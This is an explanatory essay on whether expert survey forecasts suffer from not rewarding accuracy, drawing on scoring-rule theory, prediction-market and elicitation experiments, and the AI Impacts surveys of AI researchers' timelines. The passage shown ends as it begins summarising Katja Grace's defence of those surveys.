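# Unscored survey forecasts: does it matter that experts are not rewarded for accuracy?

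## Why critics distrust forecasts that nobody scores

An expert survey asks people who know a field how likely some event is, or when they expect it to happen. Most such surveys collect unscored forecasts, meaning the forecasters gain or lose no money or reputation when the outcome becomes known. Since 2016, for example, the research group AI Impacts has asked machine-learning researchers when machines will match humans at every task. Critics argue that the answers deserve less trust than forecasts from people with something at stake.

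Suppose three people each believe that an event has a 30% chance of happening this year. The first fills in a survey. She may receive a fixed payment for completing it, but she would receive the same sum if she had written 3% or 90%. The second trades on a prediction market, where a typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so observers can read its price as a probability (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004, *Prediction Markets*). If the price is 45 cents, he can sell and, by his own estimate, make an average of 15 cents per contract. If his estimate is wrong, he may well lose money. The third enters a forecasting tournament, where many people forecast the same questions and the organisers rank them by accuracy. Success brings status. For example, the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament for the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2013, gave its top 2%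 of forecasters each year the title of superforecaster.

### How to pay for a probability

An accuracy payment is a reward that depends on how close a forecast came to the outcome. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a review of how economists elicit beliefs, traces the idea that bets reveal beliefs back at least to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926. "Close" needs a careful definition, because some natural definitions reward people for misstating their beliefs.

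The usual choice is a proper scoring rule, a formula for grading probabilities under which forecasters expect the best score by reporting what they truly believe. The best known uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Take the forecaster who believes 30%, and offer her $10 × (1 − Brier score). If she reports a probability r, her score will be (1 − r)² when the event happens and r² when it does not, so she expects on average

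$10 × [1 − 0.3(1 − r)² − 0.7r²].

If she reports 30%, her expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, and her expected payment is $7.90. Reporting 40% raises the expected score to 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.22 and lowers the expected payment to $7.80. For any report r, the expected score is 0.21 + (r − 0.3)², so she does best only by reporting her honest forecast of 30%. The 0.21 comes from her uncertainty about the event, which her report can't change.

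Now offer her $10 × (1 − absolute error) instead. The error is 1 − r if the event happens and r if it does not, and her expected payment becomes

$10 × [1 − 0.3(1 − r) − 0.7r] = $7 − $4r.

Her expected payment falls steadily as r rises. She expects $5.80 if she honestly reports 30% and $7.00 if she reports 0%. For the same reason, anyone who believed the probability was above 50% would report 100%. A survey that paid for closeness in this everyday sense could therefore collect answers of 0% from many people whose considered estimate was 30%.

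The proper rule gives the forecaster little financial incentive to report her exact belief or to do research. Misreporting costs her, on average, $10 times the square of the distance from her belief, so an answer ten percentage points off costs her ten cents. Suppose an afternoon's reading would move her estimate from 30% to either 20% or 40%, with equal chances. She would then expect $8.40 or $7.60, an average of $8.00, which is ten cents more than she would expect without the reading. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, consider a forecaster who can flip a biased coin as often as she likes, at a fixed cost per flip, before stating the probability of heads. Every proper rule rewards her for reporting her belief honestly, but the rules differ in how many flips they make worth paying for.

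Raising the stakes from $10 to $1,000 helps, because the ten cents become ten dollars. But the derivation above assumes that the forecaster cares only about her average winnings, and with larger sums she may not. With $10 at stake, reporting 30% gives her $9.10 or $5.10, depending on whether the event happens, while reporting 50% gives her $7.50 for certain. A cautious person might give up the 40 cents in average winnings for that certainty. Schlag and colleagues report experiments in which subjects move their answers away from the extremes in this way. One remedy is to let the score set the chance of winning a fixed prize, so that even a cautious forecaster does best by reporting honestly.

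If an experiment adds a small accuracy payment and forecasts don't improve, it may have tested an incentive worth a few cents.

### What an unscored survey lacks

The critics' complaint bundles together several arguments, and they do not all have the same remedy.

One objection is that respondents may not make much effort. Working out a probability is tiring, and they receive the participation payment whether or not they try. Schlag and colleagues warn that subjects may click through questions about their beliefs, especially at the end of a long session. They cite a 1996 experiment in which half the subjects indicated that without accuracy payments they would have given different answers, often easier ones. These self-reports do not show how much accuracy would have suffered. A market also rewards people for finding things out, whereas a survey respondent has no comparable reason to learn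 anything before answering. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) imagines a laboratory that spends about $300,000 measuring the mass of the neutrino, bets on its result before announcing it, and makes $400,000.

Hanson's deeper worry is that experts may not say what they believe. Academics, in his view, are rewarded "for telling a good story, rather than for being right". He suspects that some geologists privately found Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift plausible but kept quiet to protect their careers. If Wegener could have offered a public bet at odds implying a 20% chance that he was right, his opponents would have had to accept that figure or bet against it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades scoring political forecasts, told a master class for the website Edge about a television commentator who predicted a surge for Mitt Romney's presidential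 campaign. The commentator later explained that he had known the campaign was failing but wanted to encourage his own side. Tetlock thinks most cases are less clear, because pundits want to be accurate, protect their self-esteem and show loyalty all at once, and cannot themselves say how much each motive matters.

These examples come from people speaking in public under their own names. A confidential survey removes the audience and much of the temptation that comes with it. Respondents may still want to nudge a headline figure, or be reluctant to think badly of their own field, but Hanson's and Tetlock's cases don't show how strong those motives are on a questionnaire.

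A survey that reports a simple average or a median also gives the best forecaster the same weight as the worst. Markets weed out some forecasters through their losses. Hanson (1995) remarks in *Could Gambling Save Science?* that most commodity traders lose their stake and quit within a year, which leaves the remaining traders to set prices. A play-money market, in which traders stake points instead of their own money, might be even better at favoring good forecasters. Wolfers and Zitzewitz mention the argument that traders can build a fortune in points only by predicting accurately, whereas they can bring real money from elsewhere.

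Sorting forecasters by accuracy is useful only if skill lasts, and the tournament evidence that it does is strong. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the Good Judgment Project's top performers did not fall back towards the average, although some experts had expected them to, as lucky people do. In the second year, the averaged forecasts of five superforecaster teams beat the accuracy goals that the sponsor had set for the fourth year. A survey that keeps no scores cannot identify such people, even if several of them have answered it.

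Experts whose forecasts go unscored also get no feedback. Tetlock had geopolitical forecasts scored the way meteorologists score theirs, and a summary by the Long Now Foundation (2015) attributes much of the amateurs' success to learning from the results. Forecasters who never see a score can excuse a miss by saying that the event almost happened or will happen yet. Vague wording makes this easier, since "might happen" can cover anything from 10% to 90%. Expert surveys that ask for numbers avoid the vagueness, but respondents usually never hear how they did. Tetlock and colleagues note that Good Judgment forecasters were about as free of overconfidence as weather forecasters, and suggest this may be because bad updating damages reputations. Yet in 2015 Tetlock told another session of the master class, also published by Edge (2015), that explicit scoring and learning from feedback were still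 radical ideas in much of the intelligence community.

Paying for accuracy mainly affects forecasters' effort and candour. Weighting forecasters by track record and giving them feedback require no money, only a record of who predicted what and questions that resolve soon enough to grade. Neither approach works in its basic form for a forecast about 2060, because the outcome comes too late to pay or teach anyone. Some researchers have therefore tried reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group.

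The success of forecasting tournaments is weaker evidence that incentives work than critics sometimes assume. In Tetlock's 2005 study, 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions and struggled to beat simple statistical models. Tetlock had promised them anonymity to win their cooperation, and there were no public winners or losers. The superforecasters who later did much better had a competition to win, but they also differed in selection, training and teamwork. When Tetlock and colleagues divide up the Good Judgment Project's advantage, they credit roughly 10% each to recruiting better forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or markets, and a further 35% to better statistical methods of combining their answers. They give no separate figure for rewarding accuracy.

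### Contests that reward exaggeration

The alternatives to surveys also fall short of the incentives that theory recommends. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, observe that organisers outside the laboratory rarely pay people according to a proper scoring rule, and instead run competitions that reward whoever comes top. Rewarding the top forecaster changes what a rational forecaster should say, even if the ranking uses Brier scores.

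In a contest with one question, one entrant might believe that an event has an 80% chance of happening and the other that it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first entrant wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she considers 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she considers 80% likely, so exaggerating quadruples her chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without an element of chance can give entrants a strict incentive to be honest in every case. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives an entrant a better chance of winning.

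The winner of a 2017 competition on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball results said he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found further distortions on the public sites where many forecasters build their records. They proved that the scoring rule then in use at Good Judgment Open, a recruiting ground for superforecasters, was not proper, meaning that forecasters could sometimes expect a better score by misreporting their beliefs. Average scores also encourage people to avoid hard questions. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 would expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if she knew that probability exactly. Forecasters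 also have a reason to withhold information, because rivals can use it. Nine of the ten leading forecasters on Metaculus commented on 21% of their questions or fewer, and one top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that "it's better for me not to share". They had no comparison group, so the low figures may partly reflect a dislike of writing comments.

One of their cases concerns long-range forecasting. A highly ranked forecaster was considering whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against a large technology company within four years. Predicting "yes" could earn him points soon, but he could earn points for predicting "no" only at the end of the four years, when he expected no longer to care about his score. He therefore had reason to lean towards "yes" whatever he believed.

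Exaggerated entries do not necessarily make the combined forecast less accurate. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which a simple average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. This is plausible, since Good Judgment's own algorithm deliberately pushed the crowd's average towards the extremes. But exaggeration may make a number from a ranked contest a poor guide to what any single contestant believes.

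Having a stake in a forecast also doesn't give people knowledge they lack. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015) reported a trial of Hanson's proposal, in which economists in Stockholm set up a market for betting on which psychology papers would fail to replicate. Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) objected that few of the people betting on a hypothesis will have run an experiment on it, so most will contribute opinions. Those opinions may be well informed, but the objection is reasonable when evidence is scarce. Wolfers and Zitzewitz concede that markets are unlikely to perform well when there is little useful information to combine. They give the example of Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, about which traders were as misled as the general public.

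### Two lines of defence

Some defenders of surveys accept that accuracy is the goal but deny that paying for it helps much. Experimental economists usually do pay for it, and Decision Science News joked in *Score with scoring rules* (2009) that a researcher in the field who merely asks people for a probability invites attack. Schlag and colleagues nevertheless found their fellow researchers divided, with a sizable number content to rely on subjects' own motivation to answer well. They advise simply asking when people are fresh, face a simple question and have no reason to misreport, and paying for accuracy when tasks are complex or tedious. A long questionnaire about the distant future, sent to specialists who find the subject interesting, fits neither description neatly. In one of the experiments that compared the two approaches directly, described in 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex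 Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, incentives did not always produce better data despite their theoretical benefits.

Other defenders say that an expert survey measures opinion and was never meant as a reliable forecast. Schlag and colleagues distinguish getting the best measure of someone's belief from getting an accurate prediction, since even a perfectly measured belief can be mistaken. If the purpose is to measure belief, two of the critics' complaints no longer apply. Someone who wants to know what a profession thinks should not give extra weight to its best forecasters, and does not need to train the respondents with feedback. The complaints about effort and candour still apply, because a careless or insincere answer misrepresents opinion too. The defence also fails whenever a reader takes the survey's median date as the date to plan for.

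## What experiments show about rewarding accuracy

The best evidence that simply asking people is good enough comes from experiments in which researchers pay some participants for accuracy and not others. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) ran one such comparison in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*. They set the true probabilities of the events, so they knew how far each answer was from the truth. One group faced the binarized scoring rule, under which a better score raises the chance of winning a fixed prize. Another faced the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, in which participants in effect state how high a lottery's chance of winning must be before they would prefer it to a bet on the event. Both schemes reward honesty in theory. A third group stated a probability without being paid for accuracy.

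Neither scheme made the answers more accurate on average. Participants took longer to answer and, according to 190 Research Blog, found answering harder. Under the binarized rule, errors were larger than in the unpaid group, even among people who were good with probabilities, though skill with numbers did reduce errors under the other scheme.

An earlier review by Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) also found no significant difference in accuracy between simply asking people and using the more complex methods. But they warn against reading this as "a triumph of introspection", in a passage quoted in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024). Their caution is reasonable, because *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) cites three other experiments in which paid answers were better than unpaid ones.

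Experiments that use a task with a known probability also leave out much of what worries the critics, because participants have nothing to look up and no reputation to protect. These experiments can show whether payment makes people answer more carefully, but not whether it would lead an expert to do research or admit to an unpopular view.

### How a good rule can produce worse answers

Danz and colleagues told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance, say 80%, that a random draw had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, and asked them to report that chance. All the students could win $8 under the binarized scoring rule, and all heard that an honest answer gave them the best chance of winning. A group of 60 who also saw exactly how each possible answer would change their chances of winning misreported the probability 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for another 60 who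 did not see those figures.

The figures made hedging look attractive. A student who honestly reported 80% had a 96% chance of the prize if the urn was red and a 36% chance if it was blue. Reporting 70% changed these chances to 91% and 51%, a loss of five points and a gain of fifteen. Because red was four times as likely as blue, this lowered the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%. Some students explained afterwards that they had stayed near 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize either way. A third group had a calculator that worked out the overall chance, and still misreported 32.5% of the time.

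The experiment shows that explaining a payment rule can do harm, which may be why the binarized rule performed so badly against plain asking. It does not compare paid with unpaid answers, because every group had the same reward. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed tests of the most popular payment schemes and concluded that the incentives discourage truthful answers. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), the simpler approach of telling people that honesty will maximise their reward, without giving the formula, reliably improves accuracy. The failure of complicated schemes is therefore weak evidence that rewards don't matter.

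### Paying for care

In *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 US residents to forecast inflation over the following year and found that a simple payment for accuracy had a large effect. They offered half the participants up to $10 for the accuracy of their first forecast, an amount that halved with each percentage point of error, and offered the other half no accuracy payment for it. They set the sums to give every group about the same expected earnings, so any difference came from the link to accuracy and not from higher pay.

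The unpaid forecasts of inflation averaged 6.1% and the paid ones 2.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.1%. The paid forecasts also varied less, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points rather than 24. Drobot and colleagues wrote before the outcome was known, so they could show only that payment moved people's forecasts closer to those of professionals, who have usually forecast inflation better than the public.

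Payment seems to have worked mainly by making people take more care. Respondents with money at stake spent longer on the forecasts, rounded less and relied less on their impression of recent inflation. In a second wave of the survey, they reported searching for information only slightly more. Even with the payment, the answers had a standard deviation of 17 points, so many were far off.

For a second forecast, respondents spread probabilities over several ranges of inflation, and some of them could earn $10 times the probability they had placed on the correct range. Their forecasts were more concentrated than the unpaid ones, but some of the concentration may come from the payment formula, which is not proper. Like the payment for absolute error described earlier, it rewards people for exaggerating their confidence, here by putting all the probability on the range they think most likely.

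Drobot and colleagues cite earlier studies in which payment made no apparent difference to the public's beliefs about recessions and unemployment. The inflation result is still the clearest sign in these experiments that people can answer unscored surveys carelessly. But the respondents were members of the public answering a five-minute questionnaire about something they could easily have looked up. Specialists answering questions about their own field have less room to improve by looking things up.

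### Points instead of dollars

Defenders of unpaid forecasting often point to play-money markets. *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared two exchanges on 208 American football games. Traders on TradeSports risked their own money, while those on NewsFutures used points. The researchers recorded the price on both sites on the morning of each game. The average absolute error was 0.439 for real money and 0.436 for play money, a difference that chance could easily explain. Servan-Schreiber worked for NewsFutures, which had a commercial interest in the answer, but the prices and results were easy to check.

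Football may be an unusually favourable subject for play money, because newspapers and broadcasters cover every team in detail and traders gain little by looking for more information. When other researchers compared real-money and play-money markets on whether the Dow Jones share index would rise or fall each day, real money was significantly more accurate, although they also found no significant difference for North American team sports. Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy (2010), in *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets*, studied iPredict, which offered both kinds of contract, so their comparison avoids differences between platforms. They found no significant difference across all 44,169 trading observations, but real money was significantly more accurate when they compared contracts on the same events. The matched comparison deserves more weight, because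 the overall figures mix easy and hard events. These results suggest that real money improves accuracy on some subjects but makes little difference in sport.

Play-money traders are still scored, so these results don't justify an unscored survey, whose respondents earn neither points nor money. On NewsFutures, skilled traders had built up as much as 20,000 times their starting allowance, and the richest could bid for real prizes worth a few hundred dollars. The tie between play-money and real-money markets on football shows that points can motivate traders and sort them by skill about as well as dollars can, at least on a subject they enjoy.

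### Asking people who also trade

Markets and surveys usually attract different people, so it is hard to tell whether a difference in accuracy comes from the method or the people. The Good Judgment Project avoided this problem in the third year of its tournament by randomly assigning 535 volunteers to a prediction market and requiring them to state a probability before each order. They forecast on 113 questions, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal in the South China Sea before 2014. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average.

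Nobody rewarded the traders for the accuracy of these stated beliefs. They received a $250 gift card for taking part in at least 25 questions, and competed for a place on the leaderboard and the title of superforecaster. The researchers graded the stated beliefs, but used the grades to decide how much weight to give each person's later answers.

A simple average of all the beliefs the traders had stated did worse than the market price, with a Brier score of 0.142 against 0.114. (The researchers used a scale twice as large, so these figures are half of theirs.) Many of the stated beliefs were out of date, and keeping only the most recent fifth improved the score to 0.125. Giving more weight to people with good track records then brought it to 0.109, and pushing the result towards 0% or 100% brought it to 0.105. That was slightly better than the market price, but the difference could have been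 due to chance. Averaging the price with the stated beliefs gave a significantly better forecast than the price alone.

A one-off expert survey has fresh answers, so its nearest equivalent here is the 0.125 that the researchers reached before weighting anyone by track record. The market was still ahead at that stage, and weighting by track record closed the gap. So the critics are right that a survey loses accuracy by not keeping scores, even if paying for accuracy would add nothing. The comparison probably makes surveys look more accurate than they are, because these volunteers could see the market price when they stated their beliefs. They were also highly motivated, and 70% had some postgraduate training.

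In a larger test, *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 events in either markets or polls. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. But polls of collaborating teams were more accurate than the markets when the researchers weighted people by skill and combined their answers with a statistical algorithm, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. A Scientific American article reports a 10–20% reduction in error. The market's design may partly explain this result. Hanson notes in *Elite-Only Financial Markets* that in later work on 1,300 of the project's forecasters, a market using his own pricing formula did about as well as the best polls.

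The organisers ranked the poll forecasters by Brier score, so those forecasters had as much reason to be accurate as the traders did. The test compares ways of combining scored forecasts, so the polls' victories don't support surveys in general, though some readers have taken them that way.

### Scientists predicting science

The closest parallel to an expert survey comes from researchers who forecast whether published findings in their own fields would replicate. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled four projects in which other scientists repeated 103 experiments from psychology, economics and the wider social sciences. Before the results came out, researchers gave probabilities in a survey and then traded on the same findings in a market. Gordon and colleagues describe cash rewards for trading but mention none for the survey, so the survey answers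 were probably unscored. Their analysis includes only people who both answered the survey and traded.

If any forecast of 50% or more counts as a prediction of success, the market was right on about 73% of the findings and the survey average on about 66%. The market's lead came entirely from the two psychology projects, since market and survey tied in the others. Besides the money, traders also had up to two weeks to think, could learn from one another's prices, and could stake more when they felt sure.

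Even the seven-point lead may overstate the market's advantage. Market prices and survey averages had almost the same correlation with the results, 0.58 and 0.56. The survey averages varied less from finding to finding and were mostly above 50%, so fewer of them counted as predictions of failure. The survey was nearly as useful as the market for identifying the shakiest findings.

The market implied that 63% of the findings would replicate and the survey 61%, but only 49% did. Financial incentives did not correct the researchers' shared overconfidence in their own literature. This matters for any survey of a profession about its own prospects, because neither paying for accuracy nor averaging the answers can remove an error that nearly everyone makes.

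Other replication projects also found that markets and surveys gave similar forecasts. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, survey averages and market prices had a correlation of 0.90 across 41 studies. A project on COVID-19 preprints, described in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, rewarded its survey answers as well. The survey classified 72% of claims correctly, against 69% for the final market price. The market's starting price, which the organisers calculated from the statistical strength of the original results, classified 76% correctly, so by this measure the paid forecasters did not improve on it.

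Forecasters of entirely new research have no original result to guide them. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, 39 researchers tried to predict the results of tests of 22 new social science hypotheses, and neither the markets nor the surveys showed much sign of success. The sample was small, but the forecasts may also have failed because the researchers had too little evidence, as with the markets on Iraq's weapons.

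Experts can sometimes predict new results well with almost nothing at stake. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) showed 208 academics how online workers scored on a key-pressing task under three kinds of encouragement, then asked them to forecast the scores under 15 others. The academics' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results. Five participants drawn at random would each receive $1,000 minus a penalty for squared error. An expert who missed every result by 100 points, about 5% of a typical score, would have lost $50 if drawn, but with around 213 experts taking part, the expected loss was only about $1.20. The study had no unpaid group for comparison, but it seems unlikely that such a small sum explains the accuracy of the forecasts.

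The study also casts some doubt on whether more effort or selecting the best forecasters would make experts' forecasts much more accurate. Online workers who spent longer on their forecasts were more accurate, but the evidence for academics was weaker. Academic rank and citations did not predict accuracy. Selecting forecasters by their accuracy on some treatments worked well for predicting the others among students, and the top fifth of undergraduates and doctoral students beat the academics by 15%. The same method helped less among the academics themselves.

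### Feedback and reputation

Paying people only at the end of a study gives them no chance to learn along the way. Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020) tested whether daily feedback would help 891 online workers forecast 18 events over a week in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*. One group received only a payment at the end of the week, based on Brier scores. Another received the same payment plus a daily message giving their rank. Because the outcomes were still unknown, the ranking was based on how well their answers agreed with other people's. Two more groups received daily payments based on this agreement.

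Workers offered daily payments returned more often to update their forecasts. The most accurate groups were generally the ones with the plain end-of-week payment and the daily ranking, so returning more often did not in itself produce better forecasts. All four groups had accuracy payments or a substitute for them. A week was also too short for anyone to learn from a series of results, so testing the critics' claim that experts improve when they see their own past scores would require a longer experiment.

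Professional economic forecasters have another reason to be accurate, because clients and colleagues can hold their record against them. Drobot and colleagues cite Keane and Runkle (1990), who found that a lack of payment did not harm professionals' forecasts, and note that professionals have reputations to protect. The finding is therefore weak evidence that unpaid respondents forecast just as well in anonymous surveys. Reputation can also distort forecasts. Forecasters who want attention have a reason to stand out, as entrants do in a winner-take-all contest, while those who fear embarrassment have a reason to stay close to their colleagues' forecasts.

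### Months, not decades

The football prices date from the morning of the game, the online workers forecast a week ahead, and the inflation forecasts were for one year ahead. The Good Judgment Project provides better evidence on longer-range forecasts, because some of its questions stayed open for many months. Market prices were more accurate than the traders' stated beliefs just before a question closed, but the stated beliefs were more accurate when the outcome was still months away. The researchers had suspected that this was because traders were unwilling to tie up their funds for months. The errors did not fit that explanation well, since the advantage of the stated beliefs was mainly in distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. A market's advantage over simply asking people can shrink or reverse as the outcome gets further away.

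These experiments give little reason to expect that a small payment for accuracy would change much in a survey of specialists about events decades away, provided the respondents are paying attention. The lack of track records seems to be a bigger problem. Scientific American reports that about twenty resolved questions were enough for the Good Judgment Project to start giving more weight to its better forecasters. The organisers of a long-range survey would have to judge people on questions that resolve sooner and hope that the skill carries over.

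## The AI Impacts surveys: the charge and the defence

AI Impacts and its collaborators ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asks researchers about the distant future and about dozens of nearer milestones, so readers can already grade some of the answers. Hanson's general argument, made in 1990, that forecasters need a stake in being right clearly applies to ESPAI, but the survey's own critics have mostly complained about other things. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, answers the main objections she knows of. They include a low response rate, skipped questions, an excess of worried respondents and the influence of funders, but not the lack of payment for accuracy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, faults expert surveys because optimists may be overrepresented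 and because answers change with the wording.

### Fifty dollars for a quarter of an hour

For the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022. They told recipients that the results would be anonymised, and received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses.

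They had first tested the invitation on two pilot groups, each 5% of the list, and offered only one of them $50 for taking part. That group responded at a substantially higher rate, so they offered everyone $50, or an equal donation to charity, regardless of how accurate their forecasts turned out to be. The survey took about 15 minutes.

The $50 was meant to make the sample representative, and this aim can conflict with getting careful forecasts. A payment attracts people who would otherwise have ignored a survey about the future of AI, including some who have thought little about it. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive. This makes the survey weaker as a guide to what will happen, though not as a measure of what the profession thinks.

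For each milestone, half the respondents saw the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimated how many years it would be until the milestone had each probability of having been reached. The others saw three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability that the milestone would be reached by each one. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, which gave them a probability for every year, and then averaged the curves. The survey's "50% date" for a milestone is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, which may not be a date that any respondent gave.

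### Two dates for the same event

ESPAI describes human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" (FAOL) arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, FAOL should arrive at the same time as HLMI or soon after. Yet in 2023 the 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

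Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason. It looks like a framing effect, a change in answers caused by wording the same question differently, but the questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered the FAOL question had first forecast when four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and had named another job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, add that some people may have read FAOL as requiring employers to adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible.

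The format of the answers mattered too. People who gave years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead put it 34 years away. Those three figures may have suggested a sensible range to the second group. According to the preprint, nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the researchers gave the two equal weight. The widely quoted date of 2047 therefore depends partly on that choice. Asking only for years would have given about 2040, and asking only for probabilities about 2057.

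The researchers threw out 555 incoherent answers from 206 people, who gave AI a lower chance of reaching a milestone by a later date (for example, 60% within ten years but 40% within twenty). These made up 3% of the answers about milestones and came from 7.5% of the people who gave any. The researchers also removed 117 answers in which the probabilities added up to 100%, from people who had made the first mistake elsewhere. The people who gave these 117 answers had probably tried to divide 100% among the three periods, which suggests that they misread the question, not that they didn't care.

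### Grading the milestones

Shallow answers can still average out to a good forecast, and for a while ESPAI's seemed to. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article for the magazine Asterisk, Scott Alexander checked 32 milestones from the 2016 survey against AI's progress by 2023. Of those that AI had reached or should have reached by then, six had come earlier than the panel's median date and six later. The 352 experts had predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that it did. Only one milestone, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, had missed the date by which the experts were 90% sure AI would reach it.

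The 2022 panel answered the same questions and did much worse. By the time Alexander graded the forecasts, AI had reached nine milestones, all earlier than the panel predicted. The panel had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. AI had reached some of them before the survey began. The panel expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but a poker program had already beaten a World Series champion in 2019. The panel also expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2025, but Alexander dates that to 2021.

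The score of nine to nil is weaker evidence against the 2022 panel than it looks. Every date the panel gave was 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late by 2023. The eight surprises were also not independent, because Alexander's judges credited ChatGPT with five milestones at once. The panel's mistakes about things that had already happened are harder to excuse. Alexander considers whether respondents found it so odd to be asked about them that they assumed they had misunderstood. That can't explain the errors on the five ChatGPT milestones, which the panel had put between four and ten years away, because ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed. The panel was also poor at judging which tasks AI would manage first, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order it expected and what happened.

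Alexander suspects that respondents were mostly expressing how hard each task sounded. He starts from "Platt's Law", the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to put it about thirty years away. That is soon enough to interest an audience, but probably long enough for the forecaster to have retired before the forecast can be proved wrong. Similarly, "six years" on a survey might mean "hard but not impossible", whatever the year. If AI wrote good essays in 2023, people who had said "six or seven years" in 2016 would look prescient and people who said it in 2022 would look foolish, though both groups had reasoned the same way.

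If respondents always placed events the same number of years away, their dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. The median shift was three years, halfway between that and the zero shift expected if they had fixed dates in mind. The next survey fits the idea of a constant distance less well. Between 2022 and 2023, it would have moved the dates about a year later, but on average they moved a year earlier, and the date for HLMI came forward by 13 years, evidently because respondents had noticed ChatGPT. Their dates seem to have come partly from a habit of naming the same number of years and partly from a reaction to the latest news.

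### The hardest task on the list

In 2023 the respondents also forecast when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their combined forecast, according to the preprint, was 27 years, or about 2050, the longest for any of the 39 tasks. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19.

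Distant dates like this one have changed a great deal between surveys. By Alexander's figures, the median date for AI proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 one. The date for matching the best competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, moved from 2051 to 2027. The 2016 panel's good record in 2023 came from milestones it had expected within about ten years, so it is little evidence that dates this remote are accurate.

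Experts still disagreed widely two years after the 2023 survey. In 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts said 81% and another quarter only 30%. If AI solves one by then, the first answer will get a Brier score of 0.04 and the second 0.49, where lower is better. If it doesn't, they will get 0.66 and 0.09. But such a question can resolve "yes" at any time and cannot resolve "no" until 2040, so any early scores favour people who expect everything to happen soon.

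The fourth ESPAI might show whether researchers have become better at judging the pace of progress. AI Impacts ran it in 2024 but appears not to have published the results by December 2026. The longer AI Impacts takes to publish, the more of the forecasts will be about past events by the time readers see them.

### What Grace claims for the surveys

Grace's defence, published in October 2025, does not depend on the forecasts being accurate. She writes in AI Impacts' FAQ that there "seems little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates. She gives two reasons for collecting them anyway.

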